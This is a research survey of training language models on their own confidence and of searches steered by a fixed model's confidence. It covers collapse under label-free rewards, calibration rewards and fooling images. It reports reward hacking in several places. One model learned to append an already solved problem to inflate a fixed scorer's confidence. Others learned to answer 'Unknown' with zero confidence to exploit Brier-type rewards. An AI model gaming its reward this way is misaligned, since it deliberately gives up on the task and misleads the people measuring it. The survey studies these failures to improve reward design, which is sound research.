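Training a model on its own self-certainty produced most of the gain in mathematics that training on correct answers did, and a larger gain in programming. Zhao and colleagues link the programming results to the longer explanations that the model learned to write before its code.

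Some of the largest gains came from fixing basic faults. A 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but before this training it had answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. A confidence reward also works only if the model already has some ability. The same training did not raise a Llama base model's near-zero accuracy on mathematics, probably because that model was unfamiliar with the chat format.

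### Training choices that lead to collapse

Intuitor uses self-certainty only to compare responses. Zhao and colleagues also tried maximising self-certainty directly by gradient ascent. Accuracy rose at first, and then the model collapsed.

A likely reason is that Intuitor's comparison is unaffected when confidence rises by the same proportion for every response. Suppose three responses to a problem have self-certainties of 10, 12 and 14. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives scores of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the model's self-certainty doubled on all three, to 20, 24 and 28, the scores would be the same. Direct maximisation rewards the doubling, so the model can improve its score without choosing better responses.

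The source of the score matters too. In another test, the original model supplied the self-certainty scores throughout training. After about 100 updates, the trained model had learned to raise its score by appending a second, already solved problem to its answer. Responses suddenly became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the scores came from the model in training. A search that uses a fixed model's confidence to guide the evolution of answers could have the same weakness.

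He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five label-free rewards on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | Typical failure |
|---|---|
| Probability of the whole response | Responses become too short |
| Low average entropy per token | Responses fill up with repeated text |
| High average log probability per token | Responses fill up with repeated text |
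| Self-certainty | Accuracy declines slowly |
| Agreement with the most common answer | Accuracy declines slowly |

Rewarding a model for the probability of its whole response favors short responses, because each added token lowers that probability. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35, and one of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.00003. Averaging over tokens removes this penalty but favors long, repetitive responses, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict and adding more of it raises the average. Zhao and colleagues saw both effects. With an entropy reward, their smallest model ended up repeating a single character whatever the prompt.

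### Sharpening existing preferences

He et al. studied agreement with the most common answer in the most detail. The model samples several responses to a problem and receives a reward for each one whose final answer matches the most common answer. The share of samples that give this answer estimates the model's confidence in it, so this is also a confidence reward, but it applies to answers instead of tokens.

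The researchers trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Early on, accuracy on three competition tests matched or exceeded the accuracy from training with correct answers as the reward. Accuracy then fell while the confidence reward kept rising. The researchers varied four training settings for the five rewards, and performance eventually declined under nearly every combination. Even the most stable settings they could find led to collapse after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

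This does not necessarily contradict the stable results for Intuitor. One pass through Zhao and colleagues' 7,500 problems takes only about 59 updates, and self-certainty was among the slowest to decline in He and colleagues' comparison.

The rise and fall both follow from an effect called sharpening, in which training strengthens whatever answer the model already prefers. Suppose the majority answer has probability p. Training includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the model's current probabilities. The best the model can do with the reward held fixed is to raise p to

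p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a majority answer that starts at a probability of 0.40 rises to 0.64, 0.83, and 0.93 over three rounds. If the correct answer is a different one that starts at 0.35, it falls to 0.04 over the same rounds. A real update makes only part of this change, but He and colleagues prove that p still approaches 1 as long as the majority answer stays the same and every update raises its probability.

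Training on single problems gave results consistent with this. Each of 25 runs trained the model on one problem with an entropy-type reward. In 22 runs, the correctness of the answer did not change. In two it went from wrong to right, and in one from right to wrong. Sharpening helps overall if the model's most likely answers are mostly correct, because it stops the model from occasionally sampling worse ones.

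Effects on other problems were less predictable. He et al. trained a model separately on each of six problems for which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong. Each time, the model learned to solve two other problems that it had initially got wrong. The same two had also been corrected in the single-problem runs, so they may have been unusually easy to correct. Still, as with Tent's gains without correctly classified images, training on wrong predictions improved others.

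### Why the number of problems matters

He and colleagues used the majority reward to train on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 updates of 32 problems each. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, rewards rose while accuracy fell. Three repeat runs at each of the sizes 32, 128 and 512 gave the same pattern. Seeing the same problems repeatedly cannot have caused the fall in accuracy, because the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about 38 times in the set of 512.

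Training also stayed stable on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the majority answers were wrong, and accuracy on two competition tests still improved. According to He and colleagues, a small set may change the model only locally. After 600 updates, the distance between the original model's output probabilities and the trained model's was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. Prabhudesai and colleagues also got some of their best results from small sets (30 AIME problems and 83 AMC problems), but they used a different reward.

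*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes that this threshold arises because the problems interact through shared parameters. Sharpening of individual problems would make wrong answers more certain at any set size, but it does not explain why more problems should be worse.

In the simplest version of the theory, each problem has two possible answers, "yes" and "no", and its logit difference is

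z = u + s × v

The number u belongs to that problem alone, v is the same for all problems, and s sets the strength of the shared part. In a language model, v could be a general tendency towards short answers or a particular number. At each update the model samples three answers and receives a reward for matching the majority. If the favourite answer has probability p, the average push towards it is

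F = p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1)

Suppose half the problems favour "yes" and half favour "no", all with p = 0.62. The two groups' pushes on v cancel. If chance then moves v slightly towards "yes", the first group's p might rise to 0.65 and the second group's fall to 0.60. The pushes become 0.067 towards "yes" and 0.047 towards "no", so v moves further towards "yes". This bias grows while the favourite answers' probabilities are below 0.79, where F reaches its maximum of 0.096. Above 0.79, the group with the higher p pushes less, so the bias shrinks.

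The number of problems decides whether the bias has time to grow. With N problems, each u receives only 1/N of the training, so a larger set takes longer to pass 0.79. The shared number v receives a push from every problem, and its growth rate does not depend on N. Collapse becomes likely above roughly

N = 2.6 / (s² × ln(0.096/F₀))

where F₀ is the push at the start of training and Ding estimated the constant 2.6 from simulations. With s = 0.1 and a starting probability of 0.62, the formula gives about 510 problems, and the simulated threshold was 536. Doubling s reduces the threshold to about a quarter. In simulated runs that collapsed, the reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because every problem ended up with the same answer.

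Ding then tested the idea in a small neural network that reads six digits and decides whether the first three have a larger sum than the last three. The ordinary network collapsed more often when it was trained on more problems, as the theory predicts. A modified version used the difference between its output for the digits and its output for the same digits with the two halves swapped. This subtraction cancels any change that raises the output equally for all inputs. The modified network never collapsed. When Ding added a shared term back, collapse returned, and it occurred in nearly every run when the term was strong enough.

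This is good evidence that a shared direction caused the collapse in that network, but the theory was much worse at predicting individual cases. Simulations based on each network before training predicted the outcome correctly 71% of the time, no better than always predicting collapse. One type of network that should have been safe according to the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so it is unknown whether the same mechanism produces the threshold between 128 and 512 problems.

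Rewarding a balance between "yes" and "no" answers worked less well than removing the shared direction. It stopped the network from giving the same answer to every problem, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network learned a balanced rule unrelated to the task, which is one of the arbitrary low-entropy solutions that theory allows. The nuclear norm also can't detect whether a balanced rule is related to the task.

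### Scoring stated confidence against labels

When labels are available, a reward can penalise a model for being confident and wrong. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) had language models answer a question and state their confidence c as a number. They calculated the reward with one formula for correct answers and another for wrong ones. The table gives the average reward for a model that states its true chance of being right.

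| Reward | If right | If wrong | Chance 0.3 | Chance 0.6 | Chance 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Brier score only | −(1 − c)² | −c² | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Brier-1 | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Brier-2 | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Log-1 | 1 + ln c | ln(1 − c) | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.57 |

A model can also give a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near 0, for a reward of about 0. That is higher than the reward for an honest attempt wherever the table shows a negative number. With the Brier score alone, this is true of any question the model is not certain to get right. With Brier-2 it is true when the chance of being right is below 0.5, and with Log-1 when that chance is below about 0.65, but with Brier-1 it is never true.

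The models learned to exploit this loophole. These are the accuracies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after training. HotpotQA-Modified contains questions about several texts, and Tan and colleagues removed some of the texts to make the questions harder.

| Reward | BigMath, medium | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 75.5% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
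| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier-1 | 74.8% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Brier-2 | 75.2% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Log-1 | 69.8% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |

Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On HotpotQA-Modified, Brier-2 lowered accuracy by about 16% in relative terms on easy questions and by 54% on hard ones, as one would expect if the model answered "Unknown" mainly on questions it was likely to get wrong. Brier-2 did little harm on BigMath, where the model usually had a good chance of being right, so a designer who tested the reward only on BigMath could easily miss the problem.

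Tan and colleagues prove which combinations are safe. A safe reward must make it best to state the true probability, and it must not give more for a wrong answer than for a right one as confidence approaches 0. Brier-2 fails the second condition because at c = 0 it gives −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Brier-1 meets it because it gives 0 for both.

Models trained with the correctness-only reward were generally the most overconfident. On BigMath, Brier-1 produced well-calibrated confidence with almost no loss of accuracy. The trend was similar for other data sets and models, except for one model on DeepMath that often wrote its answers in an invalid format.

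### Choosing among classifiers

These rewards create the same biases when a search only compares finished models. A search that ranks language models by the probability of their whole responses will favour models that give short responses, and one that uses average entropy will favour models that repeat themselves. The search can pick a candidate that already behaves this way, so no model needs to learn the behaviour from the reward.

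An ordinary classifier cannot give a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, since the confidence of its top class is at least 1/K. With two classes, that minimum is 0.5. With 1,000 classes it is only 0.001, and a version of the loophole opens again. Suppose one candidate is 80% accurate and always has a confidence of 0.8, while another gives all 1,000 classes almost the same probability and is right 0.1% of the time. A search could compute the Brier score for the top class alone or add up the squared errors over all classes:

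| Candidate | Brier score, top class only | Brier score, all classes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, confidence 0.8 | 0.160 | 0.36 |
| 0.1% accurate, confidence 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.00 |

Lower scores are better, so a search using the top-class version selects the useless candidate. The search should score the full set of class probabilities or include accuracy in the score, as Brier-1 does.

Other findings depend on gradient training. Tent improves a classifier by moving its embeddings, so its success is not evidence that the lowest-entropy classifier in a group is the best. The limit of 128 problems also does not apply to selection, because scoring a fixed model does not change its parameters.

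Choosing a checkpoint by the score it was trained on remains risky, as it was for BNM and the nuclear norm. In He and colleagues' runs, the reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall, so the checkpoint with the highest reward would come from after accuracy peaked. Measuring accuracy on a small labelled set could locate the peak.

The timing of the collapse may help to rank candidates. He and colleagues trained seven language models with the majority reward and recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards agreed with those based on correct answers. In a quick version of this test, the models reached that point after 14 to 195 steps. Models that lasted longer tended to gain more from later training on correct answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. They say that the test needs no labels, but finding the 1% point as they define it requires the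 correct answers.

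## Searches steered by a fixed model's confidence

Training a model on its own confidence also changes its calibration, so it is hard to tell how optimisation alone affects the link between confidence and accuracy. A cleaner test is to keep a trained model fixed and search for inputs or answers to which it gives high confidence. Researchers can measure the model's accuracy and calibration on ordinary data beforehand, and neither changes during the search. If the model's most confident predictions are then wrong, the cause must be the inputs or answers that the search selected.

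### Evolved images

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes an early example, an evolutionary search for images that used a trained classifier's confidence as the fitness. For each class, the search stored the image with the highest confidence so far. It repeatedly made random changes to a stored image and, for every class in which the new image scored higher, replaced the stored one.

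One of their classifiers read handwritten digits with an error rate of 0.94%. Within 200 generations, its median confidence in the evolved images was 99.99%, but they looked nothing like digits. A classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet was harder to fool when the search altered individual pixels. Its median confidence was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although confidence reached 99% for 45 classes. A second version of the search generated images from mathematical functions, which tend to produce symmetry and repetition. The classifier's median confidence in these images was 88.11%, about the same as for real photographs. Some of them had one typical feature of their class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, but a person would not have recognised the object.

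Nguyen and colleagues favour the explanation that such a classifier divides all possible images among its classes, including the vast majority that resemble nothing in its training data. An image can be deep inside the "baseball" region, and so get high confidence, without resembling any photograph of a baseball.

*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the experiments with longer searches and newer networks. It also tried a simpler search, which starts from a black image, changes one colour value of one random pixel at a time, and keeps the change if confidence in the target class rises. The table shows median confidence over the 1,000 classes. A query is one use of the classifier to score an image.

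| Network | Evolved pixels, 8,000 queries per class | Evolved pixels, 50,000 queries per class | One pixel at a time, 50,000 queries per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (used in the original study) | 25.9% | 99.9% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.7% | 79.5% | 98.0% |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 95.1% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

With about six times as many queries, AlexNet's confidence rose from 26% to almost 100%, though the network itself did not change. The one-pixel search altered less than 4% of each image.

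Retraining a network to recognise fooling images as a separate class helped in some cases. It lowered ResNet-50's median confidence on the evolved pixel images from 79.5% to 2.6%, but the one-pixel search, with 150,000 queries, still reached 99.7% confidence on the retrained network. In the original study, 15 rounds of retraining did not protect the digit classifier.

### Searching for self-replicating programs

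*Can AI Detect Life?* (Gupta and Adami, 2026) used a task in which the right answer is known for every possible input. Avida is a simulated computer on which small programs can copy themselves. A program of nine instructions, each chosen from 26, can take 26⁹ ≈ 5.43 trillion forms. An earlier exhaustive search had found that 36,171 of them copy themselves.

They trained seven kinds of classifier on 80% of the replicators and an equal number of random non-replicators, and kept the rest for validation and testing. They then ran 1,560 hill-climbing searches on each classifier, stopping each search after 300 queries. Each search started from a random sequence or from one instruction repeated nine times. It then repeatedly changed one instruction at random, keeping the change if the classifier gave "replicator" a higher probability. The table gives the average of the highest probabilities found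 in each search, and the share of searches in which the highest-scoring sequence was a replicator.

| Classifier | Test accuracy | Confidence, repeated start | True replicators, repeated start | Confidence, random start | True replicators, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer neural network | 99.96% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Transformer | 99.90% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
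| Convolutional network | 99.97% | 76.6% | 0.5% | 100.0% | 1.0% |
| Logistic regression | 99.96% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Support vector machine | 99.90% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Boosted trees (XGB) | 99.94% | 96.6% | 3.1% | 96.6% | 3.6% |
| Random forest | 99.90% | 40.8% | 12.7% | 74.5% | 26.0% |

Test accuracy did not predict these differences. Four of the classifiers reached full confidence with no successes. The random forest was less confident and more often right, but was still overconfident by 28 points in searches from repeated starts and 49 points in searches from random starts.

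How each classifier combines evidence probably explains part of this. Logistic regression adds up a separate weight for each instruction in each position, so a search can raise the total one position at a time, whether or not the nine instructions work together as a program. A random forest reaches 100% confidence only if all its trees agree. Boosted trees add up their outputs before converting the total to a probability, so a large total gives nearly full confidence even if some trees disagree.

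Gupta and Adami tested the effect of search pressure directly by holding the multilayer network fixed and changing only the rule for keeping candidates. Every version had about 300 queries.

| What the search keeps | Confidence, repeated start | Confidence, random start |
|---|---|---|
| Every change (random walk) | 28.7% | 19.3% |
| Improvements and some worse changes | 47.0% | 43.1% |
| Winners of small tournaments | 75.8% | 87.3% |
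| The most confident fifth of each generation | 98.3% | 99.3% |
| Improvements only | 100.0% | 100.0% |

None of these searches found a replicator, so stronger selection raised confidence without raising accuracy at all.

The test set did not show how many false positives the full sequence space contained. Half of the test sequences were replicators, compared with about one in 150 million of all sequences. In the main experiment, the network misclassified 2 of 3,618 random non-replicators as replicators. At that rate, the full space would contain about 3 billion false positives, or 83,000 for every real replicator. Two errors are a weak basis for an estimate, but even a rate ten times lower would give more than 8,000 false positives per replicator.

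This is partly a case of label shift. If the network is perfectly calibrated on the balanced data, 99.99% confidence corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 15,000 that a sequence drawn from all sequences is a replicator. The training data also contained few close misses. Most runs ended three or four changes away from the nearest replicator, but by a simple count, fewer than 1% of all sequences are within three changes of one.

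Confidence could still be a useful guide for someone able to run the programs and check whether they replicate. About one in 500,000 searches using 300 random guesses would find a replicator. Searches guided by the random forest's confidence ended at a replicator 26% of the time from random starts, so checking about four final sequences would typically be enough to find one. But none of the 1,560 final sequences from searches guided by the multilayer network was a replicator.

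Gupta and Adami conclude that all machine-learning methods share this weakness, but seven classifiers on one task are too few to support that claim. They also warn against relying on such classifiers to detect life on other planets, though they acknowledge that real instruments measure chemical spectra instead of sequences. A sample from another planet would also differ from the training data, but nobody would have optimised it for high confidence, so the hill-climbing results do not show how often it would cause a false alarm.

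### Evolving answers with language models

A search over written answers gave much better results. *Squeeze Evolve* (Maheswaran, Lakhani and colleagues, 2026) starts with 16 answers to a problem, all written by a large language model. In each of ten loops, the system draws random groups of four answers, and a model reads each group and writes one improved answer. The baseline, recursive self-aggregation, uses the same model for every step. *Squeeze Evolve* saves money by using a smaller model for much of this recombination.

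It calculates confidence from the K most likely next tokens at each point in an answer:

c = −(1/K) Σⱼ ln pⱼ

The confidence score c is higher when one token dominates, as is the self-certainty that Zhao and colleagues used as a reward. With K = 3, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give c = 2.03, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give c = 1.11. The system averages c over each answer and then over each group. It sends the groups with the lowest averages to the large model and the others to the small one.

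The table shows accuracy for one pair of models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, on two mathematics competitions (AIME and HMMT), science questions (GPQA) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench). The last column shows the average cost over the four tests.

| First answers | Recombination | AIME | HMMT | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | Small model | 90.0% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 68.9% | $0.16 |
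| Large model | Small model | 90.8% | 87.9% | 79.0% | 73.3% | $0.17 |
| Large model | Large model for the least confident groups (about one in eight), small model for the rest | 90.5% | 92.0% | 79.5% | 75.6% | $0.20 |
| Large model | Large model | 90.1% | 89.7% | 79.6% | 75.9% | $0.34 |

The third row matches the baseline in the last row at just over half the cost. Across all model pairs and text benchmarks, costs fell by a factor of 1.3 to 3.3, though the lowest-cost settings lost up to about six points of accuracy.

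Confidence accounts for only part of the gain. In the second row, which does not use confidence, having the large model write the first answers raises average accuracy by 4.1 points over the first row. Routing by confidence adds another 1.7 points. Some of this second gain may come from using the large model more often, since random routing did about as well as a confidence threshold in Ray and colleagues' pilot test. HMMT, where the gain from routing was largest, has only 30 problems.

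The router's mistakes also do little harm, because the system forms groups at random and uses confidence only to choose which model rewrites them. A confidently wrong answer is therefore no more likely than any other to enter the next round. Confidence is still a useful signal, since groups with at least one correct answer had higher average confidence than groups with none.

The paper's best-known result is 97.5% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 93.3% for the baseline at nearly four times the cost. This result does not depend on confidence either, because the system routed those groups by how many different answers each contained.

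One test used confidence as fitness in a search for a program that packs 26 circles into a square and maximizes the sum of their radii. The system sampled candidate programs with probability proportional to exp(confidence/0.5), so one extra unit of confidence made a program 7.4 times as likely to be chosen. After 50 loops, the best program scored 2.635896. AlphaEvolve, which runs and scores programs during its search, had reached 2.635862.

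The search ran none of its programs along the way, but at the end the researchers drew 128 of them, weighted by confidence, and reported the highest true score. Confidence therefore only had to produce a pool containing some good programs. The winning program also does much of the optimization itself, since it tries hundreds of layouts and improves the best ones by calculating the exact sum of the radii. Maheswaran and colleagues describe confidence as a weak signal here.

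### Picking the most confident answer

The same kind of confidence is a worse guide for choosing which answer to return. Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, examined answers by GPT-OSS-120B to LiveCodeBench problems. Overall, correct answers had higher average confidence than wrong ones. But on problems that the model solved less than 20% of the time, wrong answers had the higher average, at 9.03 compared with 8.79 for correct ones. Unusually many wrong answers also had very high confidence, and a search for the maximum finds those answers.

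They suggest that high confidence from the start can mean the model settled on one approach too early. Their score is the confidence at the end of the reasoning minus a multiple of the confidence in the early part. Choosing answers by this score gave 69.7% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, compared with 65.7% for a single random answer.

### Stated confidence inside a search

A language model can also state its confidence as a number. Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, tested such statements in an evolutionary search that plays Contexto, an online word game. The game hides a target word and ranks each guess by its similarity to the target, which has rank 1. In each round, a language model proposed words and gave the probability that its best one would be in the top 100. The search used only the true ranks as fitness, so stated confidence did not affect which proposals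 survived.

| Model | Average stated probability | Share in the top 100 | Calibration gap | Correlation of confidence with rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 47.7% | 10.0% | +37.7 points | −0.23 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 75.3% | 12.3% | +63.0 points | −0.45 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 67.9% | 7.3% | +60.6 points | −0.21 |

A more negative correlation is better because lower ranks are closer to the target. Gemma was therefore the best at distinguishing good proposals from bad ones, but it was also the worst calibrated. All three models were overconfident in every non-empty confidence bin, so the calibration gap equals the ECE (0.377 for Qwen).

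The wording of the question explains some of the gap. The models usually proposed three words and gave a probability for the best one, but Pan and colleagues graded the first word that the game accepted. If the other two words did no better than the first, Qwen had at most a 30% chance of getting at least one word into the top 100, still well below 47.7%.

Qwen was also overconfident outside the evolutionary loop. When it proposed one word at a time, with all its earlier guesses and their ranks in the prompt, its ECE was 0.421. The two searches spent different amounts of time near the target, so Pan and colleagues reweighted the one-word results to match the evolutionary search. This explained 40.4% of the difference in ECE, or about 0.018, and left 0.026 unexplained. Extra information cannot explain the evolutionary search's advantage, because its prompts contained less information. The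 advantage is also uncertain, because the one-word search covered only five target words and the two searches had almost the same median Brier scores (0.242 and 0.238).

The evolutionary search still worked despite the inflated confidence, because the game scored every proposal. On one target, selection by true rank solved all five games, while random selection solved one. Pan and colleagues warn that if stated confidence were added to the fitness function, the search would optimize for it, making it less trustworthy as a report.

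### Familiar data and independent checks

The searches that failed most badly could move far from their models' training data, because changing pixels or instructions one at a time does not keep an image similar to a photograph or a sequence similar to a working program. In the search that evolves answers, a language model writes each new candidate after reading earlier answers to the same problem, so the candidates remain ordinary text on a familiar kind of task. But staying close to familiar data does not by itself prevent confident errors. The confident errors on hard programming problems were ordinary samples from the model, with no search to push them towards high confidence.

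An independent check can catch such errors, and it works best if the search cannot optimise against it. When Nguyen and colleagues used the average confidence of three networks of different designs as the fitness, the search still reached a median confidence of 65.2% after 4,000 generations. A second network kept outside the search was a better check. When they evolved images on one network and tested them on another of a different design, the second gave the same label to only 17% to 21% of them. A near-copy of the model is a weak check, since the figure rose to about 64% when the two networks differed only in their random starting weights.

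The strongest checks measure the goal itself, by running a program or calculating the sum of the radii. But a check at the end of a search can only choose among the candidates the search found. Such a check would have identified a replicator among the candidates from the random forest's search, but not among those from the multilayer network's.

### How selecting models differs

A search among models keeps the data fixed and varies the classifier. It averages confidence over many real inputs, so it cannot raise the score by finding one meaningless image. It also usually tries far fewer candidates than the image experiments, which used 50,000 queries per class.

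Selecting models is riskier in other ways. A candidate model can most easily gain confidence without accuracy by enlarging its logits or collapsing to a single answer, and a fixed model can do neither. Checking the result is also often harder, because measuring a classifier's accuracy requires labels, while anyone with the Avida software can test whether a program copies itself.

Prompt search combines features of both. The language model stays fixed and the inputs are real, but a search that edits the prompt freely can arrive at wording unlike anything in the model's training data. Restricting the search to prompts that people might plausibly write would limit that risk, and a few labelled examples kept out of the search would provide the independent check.
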